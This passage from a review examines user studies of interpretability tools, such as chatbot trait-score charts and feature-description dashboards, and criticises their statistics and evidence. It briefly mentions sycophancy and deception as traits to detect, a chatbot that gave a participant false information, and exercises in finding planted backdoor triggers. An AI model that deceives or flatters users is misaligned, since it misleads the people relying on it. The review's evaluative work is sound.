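| Written by the model, did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
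| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

Annotators rated texts that failed to activate a feature as almost as good a match as real examples. This suggests that people who learned about one of these features from its examples would often expect it to activate when it doesn't. However, the annotators rated only the texts' similarity and did not predict whether the feature would activate. The check was also small and covered only features with high automated scores.

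Tian and colleagues also found errors in the opposite direction, where features with low automated scores looked interpretable on inspection. They attributed most of these cases to noise in the scoring. In an early trial, adding an automated description to the examples given to GPT-4.1-mini made its new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think some descriptions were too general. If so, people might also learn more from a few examples than from a summary of them.

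A description can also cover only some of the things that activate a unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) notes that a single description of a neuron that responds to unrelated things tends to be a vague generalization, so it groups the neuron's examples by meaning and describes each group separately. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features from Llama 3.1. They had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. They also found unexpected activations, such as a "coffee" feature activating on coffins, that a person who sees only the label would not know about.

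### Whether automated judges agree with people

There is little evidence that language models can stand in for human judges. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than people, but GPT-4 is now an old model. Transluce and EleutherAI reported more favourable results, but these concern the quality of descriptions or their similarity to human ones. They don't show whether a person who reads a description makes the same predictions as a language model that reads it. People are also an imperfect standard, since the readers in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a pattern existed.

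Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *DECODE* that errors can go unnoticed when language models both write and evaluate the explanations. Using several models and metrics does not fully solve the problem, because different models may give contradictory explanations of the same feature, and metrics can give the same explanation conflicting scores. Even when the models all agree, they may share the same bias. Kim and colleagues therefore built a tool in which experts label a small set of features by hand and a classifier extends their labels to the rest. Three experts tried it on 16,384 features. The tool is partly meant to separate features that have no coherent pattern from features that a language model has described badly, since both can receive the same low score.

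Someone could read a feature's description, correctly predict which texts activate the feature, and still be wrong about how the model would respond if they amplified it. Wang and colleagues compared the automated scores of 90 sparse autoencoders with how well their features could steer three small language models. They steered a model by amplifying a feature. Another language model then judged whether the text moved towards the described concept while staying fluent and on task. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship disappeared when the researchers selected the features that were best for steering.

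## Randomized trials of displays of a chatbot's internal activations

Three researchers at the MIT Media Lab have run two randomized trials of charts that show ordinary users a chatbot's trait scores. In the first trial, people liked the chart, but it had no measurable effect on the chatbots they designed. In the second, people who saw a chart gave the chatbot trait ratings that were closer to its scores. But the charts displayed those scores, so the trial can't show whether people learned how the chatbot behaves or only how to read the chart.

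### How activations become a chart

A trait's direction is the difference between a model's average activations under opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. Claude wrote five pairs of instructions for each trait and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, from which the model generated 400 responses. Another language model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that did not fit the instructions.

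Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, their paper on the second trial, calculate the score as:

*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

Here **v** is the trait's direction, and **a** is the activation at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model starts to reply. The first trial took **a** from the end of the chatbot's instructions and divided by ‖**v**‖ instead of ‖**v**‖². Dividing by the square measures the score in units of the distance between the two averages, so the compassionate average scores exactly 1 more than the detached average.

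Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the compassionate average is (3, 2) and the detached average is (−1, 2), subtracting the detached average from the compassionate one gives **v** = (4, 0), and ‖**v**‖² is 16. If the activation before the next reply is **a** = (2, 5), then **a** · **v** is 8 and the score is 8/16 = 0.5.

Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so the researchers rescaled them. Claude wrote instructions meant to push each trait as far as possible in each direction. The researchers simulated conversations under those instructions and recorded the highest and lowest scores, *s*ₘₐₓ and *s*ₘᵢₙ.

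displayed score = min(*s* / *s*ₘₐₓ, 1) if *s* > 0

displayed score = min(*s* / *s*ₘᵢₙ, 1) if *s* ≤ 0

If the highest empathy score were 1.25, a raw score of 0.5 would appear as 40% "empathetic". A negative score appears under the opposite label, "unempathetic".

The circular chart, which the researchers call a sunburst, has two rings. The inner ring groups the labels by colour, with green for desirable traits, red for potentially harmful ones and grey for style. Each wedge in the outer ring gets longer as its score rises, so a user can see the chatbot's overall profile at a glance. In the MIT Media Lab interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn compared the display to a brain scan and suggested that such tools could become as common as nutrition labels.

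### The first trial

In the first trial, 80 people recruited online wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support through difficult times. They predicted, from 0 to 10, how strongly it would show each of eight traits. After predicting, 42 of them saw the chart, while the others saw definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could change the instructions.

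The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 trait labels. (Each of the eight traits has a label at both ends, but the researchers left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored on it.) People expected their chatbots to be more encouraging (*d* = 1.19), honest (1.06) and empathetic (0.74) than the scores indicated, and less serious (−1.82) and less sycophantic (−0.42).

The count of 11 errors overstates how poorly people predicted the scores, because it includes both ends of three traits. One mistaken belief, such as expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy, could therefore contribute to two errors. People also had a fair idea of which instructions would produce higher scores. Their predictions rose with the scores on all 15 labels, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68.

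The scale may explain part of the disagreement. Participants gave their ratings before anyone explained the chart, whose upper end was the highest score the researchers could produce. Someone who rated a very kind chatbot 9 out of 10 could have judged its replies correctly and still overestimated its score. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the chart's scale may have made the predictions look more extreme.

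In the interview, Pataranutaporn said that people had predicted the chatbot's personality incorrectly on 11 of 15 traits. This overstates the result, because the trial compared predictions with scores rather than with the chatbots' behavior. Karny and colleagues also describe an optimism bias, in which people overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones, but the evidence on undesirable traits is limited. Of the harmful labels, people significantly underestimated only "sycophantic", and the sycophancy score fitted its validation data only moderately well.

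Participants made their predictions before the chart appeared, so the trial did not test whether seeing it improved their accuracy. After the chat, they rated only how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour. The two groups gave similar ratings (*p* = .525) and designed and used their chatbots in similar ways.

| Measure | With chart | Without chart | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | .042 |
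| Got the character they wanted (1–7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | .315 |
| Different versions of the instructions | 1.64 | 1.58 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | .452 |

In the abstract of the published conference version, which gives the same sample size and number of traits (11), Karny and colleagues state that the interface significantly increased trust. The evidence for this is weak. The group assigned to see the chart was already slightly more trusting before the chat, and the change in trust over the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .437). Trust after the chat was also the only one of ten survey comparisons that was significant. If those comparisons were independent and the groups did not really differ, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

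People with the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. The researchers suggest that the chart had no visible effect on the designs because the task was too easy, since most sensible instructions would produce an acceptable support chatbot. This is plausible, and most people in both groups hardly revised their instructions. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot was not prioritizing them, and then received false information from it. The chart is meant to give this kind of warning, but this is a single case, and the truthfulness scores were the least well validated.

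### The second trial

The second trial tested whether people's ratings of a chatbot came closer to its trait scores when they could see a chart. The researchers switched to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger open model, because the smaller ones they tried behaved inconsistently in conversation. They scored six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness.

Each of the 246 participants used two ready-made chatbots in separate sessions, in an order that varied between people. One was a helpful assistant, and the other was a bold character that gave opinions and would play any role the user proposed. In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted freely for ten minutes and rated the traits again.

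Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

- 81 people again saw only definitions of the traits.
- 85 people saw a static chart, which the program computed from the chatbot's instructions and never changed.
- 80 people saw a chart that updated after every message, a line of dots that traced one trait through the conversation, and alerts that pointed out the largest change.

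The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the trait scores with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which they call calibration error:

RMSE = √( (1/6) Σ (ratingₜ − scoreₜ)² )

Ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1, and the sum covers the six traits. Squaring the differences gives large misses more weight. Someone whose rating is 0.6 away from the score on every trait has an error of 0.6.

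A chatbot's scores change during a conversation, so the researchers compared the ratings with the initial scores, the final scores and the average over all turns. Their main measure was the distance between the ratings after the chat and the average scores. The table gives the difference between the control group and the two chart groups combined. Negative values mean people with a chart had smaller errors.

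| Ratings and scores compared | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, with initial scores | −0.49 | < .001 |
| After the chat, with initial scores | −0.34 | .013 |
| After the chat, with final scores | −0.35 | .009 |
| After the chat, with average scores (main measure) | −0.36 | .008 |

On the main measure, people with the updating chart also had smaller errors than people with the static chart (*d* = −0.32, *p* = .037). Karny and colleagues conclude that both charts helped, but the combined result does not establish that the static chart did, and they do not report a separate test of it against the control group. If errors varied by a similar amount in all groups, the two effect sizes imply that the updating chart reduced error by about 0.5 standard deviations and the static chart by about 0.2. A trial with about 80 people per group would often miss an effect of 0.2.

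The charts helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot. People had found it harder to rate in the first session, and its scores changed slightly more in simulated conversations.

The size of the improvement in the original units is unclear. The average error was about 0.6 to 0.7 in the first session, and the paper reports that people without a chart did not improve. Its discussion of individual cases gives an average error of 0.33 for the two chart groups. A drop that large would imply a much larger effect than 0.36, so the figures are hard to reconcile.

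Karny and colleagues did not pre-register the trial, and they recommend it for future replications. This matters most for the comparison between the two charts. The updating chart was significantly better when they compared the ratings after the chat with the average scores, but not when they used the initial or final scores. They argue that the average is the natural choice because participants rated the chatbot after a whole conversation, and the result became somewhat stronger when they adjusted for each person's first-session error (*p* = .018). Without pre-registration, readers cannot check that the researchers chose the average before seeing the results. The advantage of the two chart groups combined depends less on this choice because it was significant on all four measures.

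### Confidence with and without a chart

Before the first session and after the second, participants rated their ability to predict the chatbot. In the control group, the average rating rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = .046). Karny and colleagues report no increase in the groups that saw a chart, which they interpret as a sign that the charts tempered overconfidence. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), they wrote that transparency had reduced overconfidence.

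They do not report a direct comparison of the changes in the different groups, and both claims need one. Finding a significant rise in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. The *p*-value implies that the control group's true rise could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points. If ratings in the chart groups had risen by 0.2 points, for example, that rise would probably not have been significant, and neither would its difference from the control group's rise.

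The first trial compared the changes directly and found no significant difference (*p* = .159). If anything, confidence in predicting unintended behaviour rose more among people who saw the chart.

The results for trust also differ. Trust was higher with the chart in the first trial. In the second, it rose by 0.27 points (*p* = .014) in the control group but not in the groups with charts. The tasks were different, and people may feel differently about a chatbot they have designed themselves. Still, the second trial does not support the idea that seeing a chart makes people trust a chatbot more.

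### The chart and the reference answers

The main objection to the second trial is that the researchers judged people's ratings against the same trait scores that the charts displayed. This was most obvious before the chat, when people in the chart groups filled in their ratings with the chart beside the form. This leakage affects the comparison that showed the largest effect.

Karny and colleagues treat the ratings people gave before the chat mainly as a check that they could read the chart. Anyone who copied the chart accurately would have had an error close to zero, so the moderate effect suggests that many people misread it or chose to give different ratings.

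The researchers reply that people could not have seen the answer on the chart when giving their ratings after the chat, because they had to combine information from many turns to judge the whole conversation. One result supports this reply. The updating chart ended on the final scores, yet people who saw it were not significantly closer to those scores than people who saw the static chart. They would have been much closer if most of them had copied the last chart.

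But people could have combined the scores without thinking about the chatbot's replies. The line of dots showed every earlier score for a trait, so a user could estimate the average by eye. Participants also said they used the chart when making their ratings, and those with the updating chart reported using it more than those with the static one (*d* = 0.46).

The instructions did not clearly ask for an overall judgement. After the chat, people had to "rate the activation level" of each trait, but the form did not specify whether to consider the beginning, the end or the average. "Activation level" may also have meant different things to different groups. On the chart, activation was the percentage that appeared when a user pointed at a wedge. People who had never seen a chart could only guess that it meant how strongly the replies showed the trait.

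The charts could also have reduced error by showing people how to use the scale. Suppose a chatbot's six scores are all either 0.3 or −0.3, and three people rate it.

| Ratings | Traits rated in the right direction | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or −0.9 for every trait | 6 of 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 or −0.3 for every trait | 5 of 6 | 0.24 |
| 0 for every trait | None | 0.30 |

The first person knows which way the chatbot leans on every trait but has the largest error. The person who expresses no opinion and the person who gets one trait backwards both have smaller errors. A chart with mostly short wedges could therefore reduce people's error by leading them to give more moderate ratings, even if they learned nothing about which traits the chatbot had. Karny and colleagues do not report how often people got the direction right.

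One participant, P224, shows how much the choice of reference answer matters. P224 saw the updating chart and asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy at +1, the highest possible value. Karny and colleagues agree that the replies "read as supportive on the surface", but the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the rating was 1.38 away from the reference answer. That error would produce an RMSE of 0.56 even if the other five ratings were perfect.

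P224 had looked at the chart but preferred to judge the replies: "I can read how the AI responded and know whether it was honest". Karny and colleagues present this as a failure to use the available information. They argue that internal scores can reveal things that are not visible in the reply, such as a model giving in to a user's bias. That is a good reason to look inside a model for signs of sycophancy or deception, but it is less convincing for empathy, because a user who asks whether a chatbot is empathetic usually wants to know how it responds to them. To show that P224 was wrong, the researchers would need evidence that the negative score predicted something about the chatbot's behaviour that P224 had missed.

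Another participant, P229, had a much smaller error. P229 asked the chatbot nine questions on subjects from national politics to retirement savings and watched the chart change after each one. P229 had expected the chatbot to be empathetic (+0.4) but finally rated its empathy at −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46. P229 may have learned something about the chatbot or may have adopted the chart's score, since either would produce the same small error.

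The first session, in which people saw no charts, has the same problem. After ten minutes of conversation, people's ratings were further from the scores than before. For the assistant, the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 against the initial scores, and it was 0.64 against the average scores. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a chatbot's replies does not help people form an accurate picture of its underlying behaviour. But the same result would appear if people judged the replies well and the scores measured something else.

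### How well the scores track behaviour

The researchers tested the scores in three ways before the second trial. The first test repeated the first trial's check of how closely the scores follow the intended level of a trait, this time with 100 sets of instructions per trait, which Claude wrote at ten levels. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, clearly better than in the first trial. The scores for toxicity and sycophancy had at first fitted poorly in the second trial too, until the researchers generated more responses and used a stronger model to judge them.

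The second test checked whether people agreed with Claude's levels. Three people, including an author of the paper, rated 60 of the sets of instructions. Their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. This supports using Claude's instructions as a standard for comparison, but the raters did not judge the chatbot's replies.

For the third test, the researchers simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait or its opposite. On average, the scores moved in the intended direction. Messages meant to bring out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The program measures the score at the end of the user's message, before the assistant replies, so an emotional message might raise the empathy score even if the reply is cold.

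Independent research suggests that directions like these are meaningful. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes research that found directions in a model's activations that help it select a persona to suit the context. But a real direction can still give a misleading reading for a particular reply. Deciding whether P224 was wrong would require comparing the scores with people's ratings of the chatbot's replies in a conversation, which none of the three tests did.

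P224's case also depends on where zero falls on the scale, because the display shows any score below zero as "unempathetic". The method always puts the compassionate and detached averages one unit apart, but it does not ensure that zero falls between them. In the earlier example, the two averages scored 0.75 and −0.25. If the first number in each average were 4 lower, the averages would be (−1, 2) and (−5, 2). The direction would still be (4, 0), but the scores would be −0.25 and −1.25, so even the average compassionate response would appear as unempathetic.

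R² can't detect a constant shift in the scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves R² unchanged. Such a shift could arise because the researchers built each direction from activations averaged over whole responses but took the scores from the last word or word-piece of the user's message. A drop in the score during a conversation may therefore be better evidence that the chatbot has changed than a negative score is that the chatbot is cold.

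The topic of conversation may also affect the empathy score. The detached instructions told the model to focus on facts as well as to dismiss feelings, so the direction may partly separate factual answers from emotional ones, and a factual answer could score low without being uncaring. In one conversation, the score fell from about zero to −0.65 when the user, P146, changed the subject to personal finance. P229's questions about politics and savings also produced low scores.

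P146's case is also some evidence for the scores. P146 had only the static chart, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic. After reading the replies, P146 disagreed, calling the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rating its empathy at −0.7. That rating agreed with the score's average of −0.51 over the nine turns after the change of subject, which P146 could not see. The researchers chose a few cases to illustrate how people used the charts, so these cases cannot show how often such agreement occurs.

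### Replications and similar trials

No independent group appears to have repeated either trial. The second trial used a different model and task from the first, and three of its six traits were new, so it does not replicate the first. Both models are small and date from 2024. Karny and colleagues say that their directions, and possibly their findings about users, may apply only to the model they tested. They also note that harmful changes in a chatbot's behaviour may develop over many sessions, while participants in the second trial chatted for 20 minutes in total.

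The closest studies of similar tools addressed different questions. *ConceptViz* (2025) evaluated a tool for exploring features with 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models, so it provides little evidence about lay users. A study of TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user, found that people reported a better experience and a greater sense of transparency.

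## Small user studies, interviews and observed sessions

Small studies are good for finding out how people come to misread an interpretability interface, because researchers can watch them use it and ask what they are thinking. If a quarter of all users would misread a chart in the same way, a random sample of eight people has a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). Small studies are less suited to measuring how much a tool helps. With ten people in each of two groups, a simple comparison reliably detects only a very large effect (Cohen's *d* of about 1.3). Many small studies also lack a second group or a test of understanding.

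### A dashboard of a chatbot's guesses about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built the TalkTuner dashboard on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each recognize one category:

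*p* = σ(**x** · **θ**)

Here **x** is the activation, **θ** is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute, with confidence as a percentage. Users can also pin a category, such as "male". The program then pushes the model's activations towards that category, and the chatbot answers again.

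| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on the conversations written by models | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Pinning changed answers as intended | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Participants in the most common category | 17–19 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 19 of 19 | Not asked |

The second row comes from 30 questions per attribute, which the researchers chose because the answers might depend on the user. GPT-4 judged whether each pair of answers matched the two kinds of user.

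Nineteen people then tried the system. All had a degree, nine had a doctorate, and most had a background in science or technology. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using the plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard for another and the dashboard with controls for the third. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to see the chatbot's estimates at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Participants in the first MIT trial also liked the trait chart, though it had no measurable effect on their chatbots. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their participants understood the model better.

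After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. The participants were so alike that a panel always showing "adult", "female" and "college" would have done better, at 82% to 86%. The study therefore can't show how well the dashboard tells different people apart. Over all turns, the estimates were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

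The dashboard can accurately show what the model has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong. One participant, P4, a man, asked what to wear and kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard showed that the model had classed him as female, which explained the suggestions. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its inferences about them were correct. That is a sensible way to judge the chatbot's advice but a poor way to judge the dashboard, since a faithful display has to show the model's mistakes.

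The best evidence for TalkTuner comes from the controls that let users change attributes such as their gender. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by using them. One participant (P4) asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days after he set his socioeconomic status to "low". The researchers had not expected this bias. Three people got more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. Users could see these differences by comparing the answers from before and after a change.

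However, each discovery rests on a few comparisons. Pinning an attribute may also push the activations further than an ordinary conversation would, so a man who pins "female" may get a different answer than a woman would. Participants did not have to predict the new answer before seeing it, so the study does not show whether they had learned how the model uses its estimates.

### Near-perfect scores with no comparison group

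ELIA is a web application that gives newcomers three views of OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. One page shows feature attributions as a heatmap, another shows where the user's prompt falls among different kinds of task, and the third shows a circuit graph. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested usability and comprehension with 18 computer science undergraduates. The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices, who had little experience with language models, averaged 0.95, students with intermediate experience averaged 0.98, and experts averaged 1.00. Experience did not correlate significantly with scores (ρ = 0.30, *p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the knowledge gap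 between novices and more experienced users.

The results do not support that conclusion. With nine questions, an average of 0.95 means about one wrong answer for every two novices. Experts could hardly do better, so the test could not have revealed a large gap even if one existed (a ceiling effect). The sample is also too small for the lack of a significant correlation to mean much. With 18 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have made no difference or a considerable one.

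A bigger problem is that the study describes no group that saw the charts without the explanations. Novices might have scored 0.60 without the explanations, or 0.95 anyway because the questions were easy. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context, so the explanations were not their only help.

A student could also have understood every explanation and still been misled about OLMo-2. Eidt and Feldhus used an automated checker to compare the explanations' claims with the underlying data, and it confirmed 87% to 100% of them, depending on the chart. But for the more abstract claims, the checker relied on Qwen, the model that had written them. Qwen accepted its own claim that the last layers (the final stages of processing) act as a "decision-making hub" because this fitted a general principle about late layers, but such a principle is weak evidence of what OLMo-2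 did with a particular prompt.

The students' complaints are more informative than their scores, because a designer could act on them without knowing exactly how much ELIA improves comprehension. The students found the heatmap confusing and rated it lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5. The main circuit graph overwhelmed them with detail, and they found a tool that isolated one part of it much clearer.

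### Tools for browsing features

The evaluation of *ConceptViz* measured only usability. Its 12 participants spent 20 minutes looking for the feature in Gemma 2 2B most relevant to "negative emotions", and another 20 exploring a subject of their choice. They then rated the tool, and the average ratings were between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. The paper does not report which features they chose or whether their choices were good, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone understood a feature correctly.

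A demonstration with an expert user better shows what the tool can reveal. One feature had the description "references to plants and plant-related topics". A chart compared how strongly each text activated the feature with how closely the text matched the description. One text activated the feature strongly but matched poorly, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The expert concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word itself. Someone who read only the description would have missed this, but one demonstration does not show how often ordinary users would notice it.

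The tool also lets people amplify a feature and see how the model's writing changes. One participant said that users sometimes need several attempts to find anything meaningful. Someone who keeps trying until the output fits their expectations may become more confident in a mistaken belief.

*ConceptViz* takes its feature descriptions and example texts from Neuronpedia, but its participants used a different interface, so it is not a user study of Neuronpedia. Transluce compared its neuron descriptions with an expert's, but this was not a user study of Monitor, the tool in which people browse those descriptions. Neither result shows whether users of Neuronpedia or Monitor form correct beliefs about a model. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that almost all evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other methods, mainly ones that score parts of the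 input.

### Experiments that measured learning

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured learning in a randomized experiment. Their web page runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and animates how it turns a sentence into probabilities for the next word. Users can type their own text and change settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words.

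The researchers randomly assigned 90 people who knew little about generative AI to spend up to 45 minutes using the tool, reading a blog post or watching a series of videos. Everyone then took a closed-book quiz of seven questions on how such models work, including how temperature affects the text they generate.

People who had used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (*p* = .021 for both). These were one-sided tests for an advantage of the tool, which makes significance easier to reach, but two-sided tests would still have given *p*-values of about .04.

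The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored no better than the blog group. The tool group was, however, significantly more confident than the video group that it could explain the basics of such a model (*p* = .047). One viewer who gave a rating of 4 out of 5 admitted to not remembering the details once the quiz began. A smooth narrative may make people feel that they understand more than they do, as fluent explanations from a language model can. Cho and colleagues suggest that experimenting with the tool helped people judge their own understanding. The results fit this idea but do not establish it, since the tool group's ratings may have matched its scores better only because it had learned more.

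The scores suggest that people learned more from the tool than from the other materials, but the paper describes no quiz before the session, so the scores don't measure how much they learned. The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 participants, some of them for failing simple questions about the material they had studied. If this removed different kinds of people from each group, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable. One participant described the tool's visuals as "useful in aiding comprehension while I was doing the quiz", which may mean that they remembered the visuals or that they kept the page open.

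Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive tutorials improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. But scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including the people who had no tutorial. Without an earlier score to compare with, this drop would not have been visible from a quiz at the end.

Cho and colleagues' quiz also covered how this kind of model works in general. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to predict what GPT-2 would write next or explain why it made a particular mistake.

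PatchLens is meant to help users investigate particular answers from a model. It uses a method called logit lens to show which words the model's internal state is closest to, for each word of a prompt and each layer of the model. Users can also do activation patching by dragging a state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. In one example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the user replaces one of the internal states with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris".

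Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in an experiment with 61 non-experts. PatchLens users were much more likely to write their own prompts (21 of 32, compared with 1 of 29) and found their tool less mentally demanding. The comparison of the two groups' knowledge afterwards was inconclusive. With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so either tool could have had a moderate advantage.

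The researchers claim neither an advantage nor equal performance. They interpret the result as evidence about what such a test measures. A quiz may well miss what people learn by tracing a particular answer, but the result fits equally well with PatchLens users having learned nothing extra. Only a test of what people learn from tracing could distinguish these explanations.

### Practitioners and researchers

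People who build models professionally can also misuse interpretability tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use them in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). In their review of research on practitioners, Lincroft and colleagues report that people who used such tools in their own work trusted the output too much and applied it beyond what the methods support. For example, an analyst might see that a model gives great weight to a borrower's number of bank accounts and conclude that closing an account would make the borrower more likely to repay, even though that weight describes how the model calculates its prediction, not what causes repayment.

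Interviews can help explain why experience does not prevent such mistakes. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Although their tasks varied, they described nearly identical difficulties. They struggled to turn a concern about a model into a question that a tool could answer, their investigations depended on other people, and their teams had no standard way of working.

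The researchers then showed early designs to seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular instruction as they work. If so, years of experience poorly predict how well someone will read an unfamiliar chart. The interviews come from a single company, though, and what people said about their work may differ from what they do.

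Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a plan to interview people who use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The investigators invite researchers from several fields to talk for 15 to 30 minutes about their projects and the problems they run into. The sheet contains no results.

Several of the people who designed PatchLens had earlier held a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research used logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of something interesting in their own prompts.

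One student, F8, wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear inside the model. F8 wrote a series of pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress", and ended with "pilot:". In logit lens, "steward" ranked high at several layers before the last layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Logit lens shows only which words an internal state is close to, so this result doesn't establish that the model reached a stereotyped answer and then suppressed it. The model may never have used "steward" to reach its answer. F8 was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

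Students at the workshop were also confused to find that the model predicts a next word at every position in the prompt, not only at the end, a misunderstanding that a quiz might have missed. Chatbot users don't see these predictions because they are shown only the finished reply. Students also had trouble with the display itself, since ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps. Several asked for a way to test whether the model used what they had found, which is partly why the researchers added activation patching to PatchLens.

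### How readers explain a highlighted word

Highlighting shows which words influenced a model but not why. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) watched eight people try to work out the reason. The researchers had trained a classifier to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by online workers, and "Chicago" was one of the words it most associated with fakes.

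Each participant read eight reviews with the classifier's predictions and highlighted words, then judged whether each review was genuine. The highlights confused all eight participants. Those who did not ignore them made up reasons that varied from person to person. With only eight participants, the true share of readers who would be confused could be as low as about 63%, even if the sample was random.

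Qu and colleagues say the invented reasons were often incorrect, but they did not score them, and they acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to why a word predicts a fake review. The study is therefore good evidence that people invent explanations for highlights they do not understand, but it cannot show how often those explanations are wrong.

Fake reviews may mention "Chicago" more often because the people who write them tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city. In support of this, a classifier trained on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles also associated city names with fake reviews. But the classifier is a logistic regression that adds up weights for individual words, so "Chicago" pushes it towards "fake" whether or not the word is part of a hotel's name. A participant could be right about why fake reviews mention Chicago and still wrongly believe that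 the classifier detects hotel names.

In the next phase, participants also saw a short explanation of each highlighted word, for example that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. Language models had proposed these explanations, and the researchers treated them as hypotheses. All eight participants began to look for patterns instead of trying to make sense of individual words. Most accepted the explanations that agreed with their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected the others.

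Qu and colleagues see this as a sign that people trusted the classifier selectively. It also means people judged the explanations by their plausibility, not their faithfulness.

In a separate study with 220 people, those who had seen the explanations were better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the highlighted words. This is good evidence that they had learned something about fake reviews, but not that they understood the classifier better, because the test did not measure whether they could predict what it would do.

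## Exercises in finding a planted fault

Researchers can train a known fault into a model, give people an interpretability interface, and see whether they find the fault. In two experiments with dog-breed classifiers, explanations often made people doubt a faulty model but did not reliably lead them to reject it. In a larger test with planted triggers, no single tool helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time. Three 2026 papers describe similar exercises with language models, but the investigators were AI agents, so the papers provide no direct evidence about human understanding.

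### Where the reference answer comes from

In the trials of trait charts, researchers judged people's beliefs against the same scores that the charts displayed. A planted fault avoids this problem because the researchers trained it into the model, so they know what is wrong without relying on the interface.

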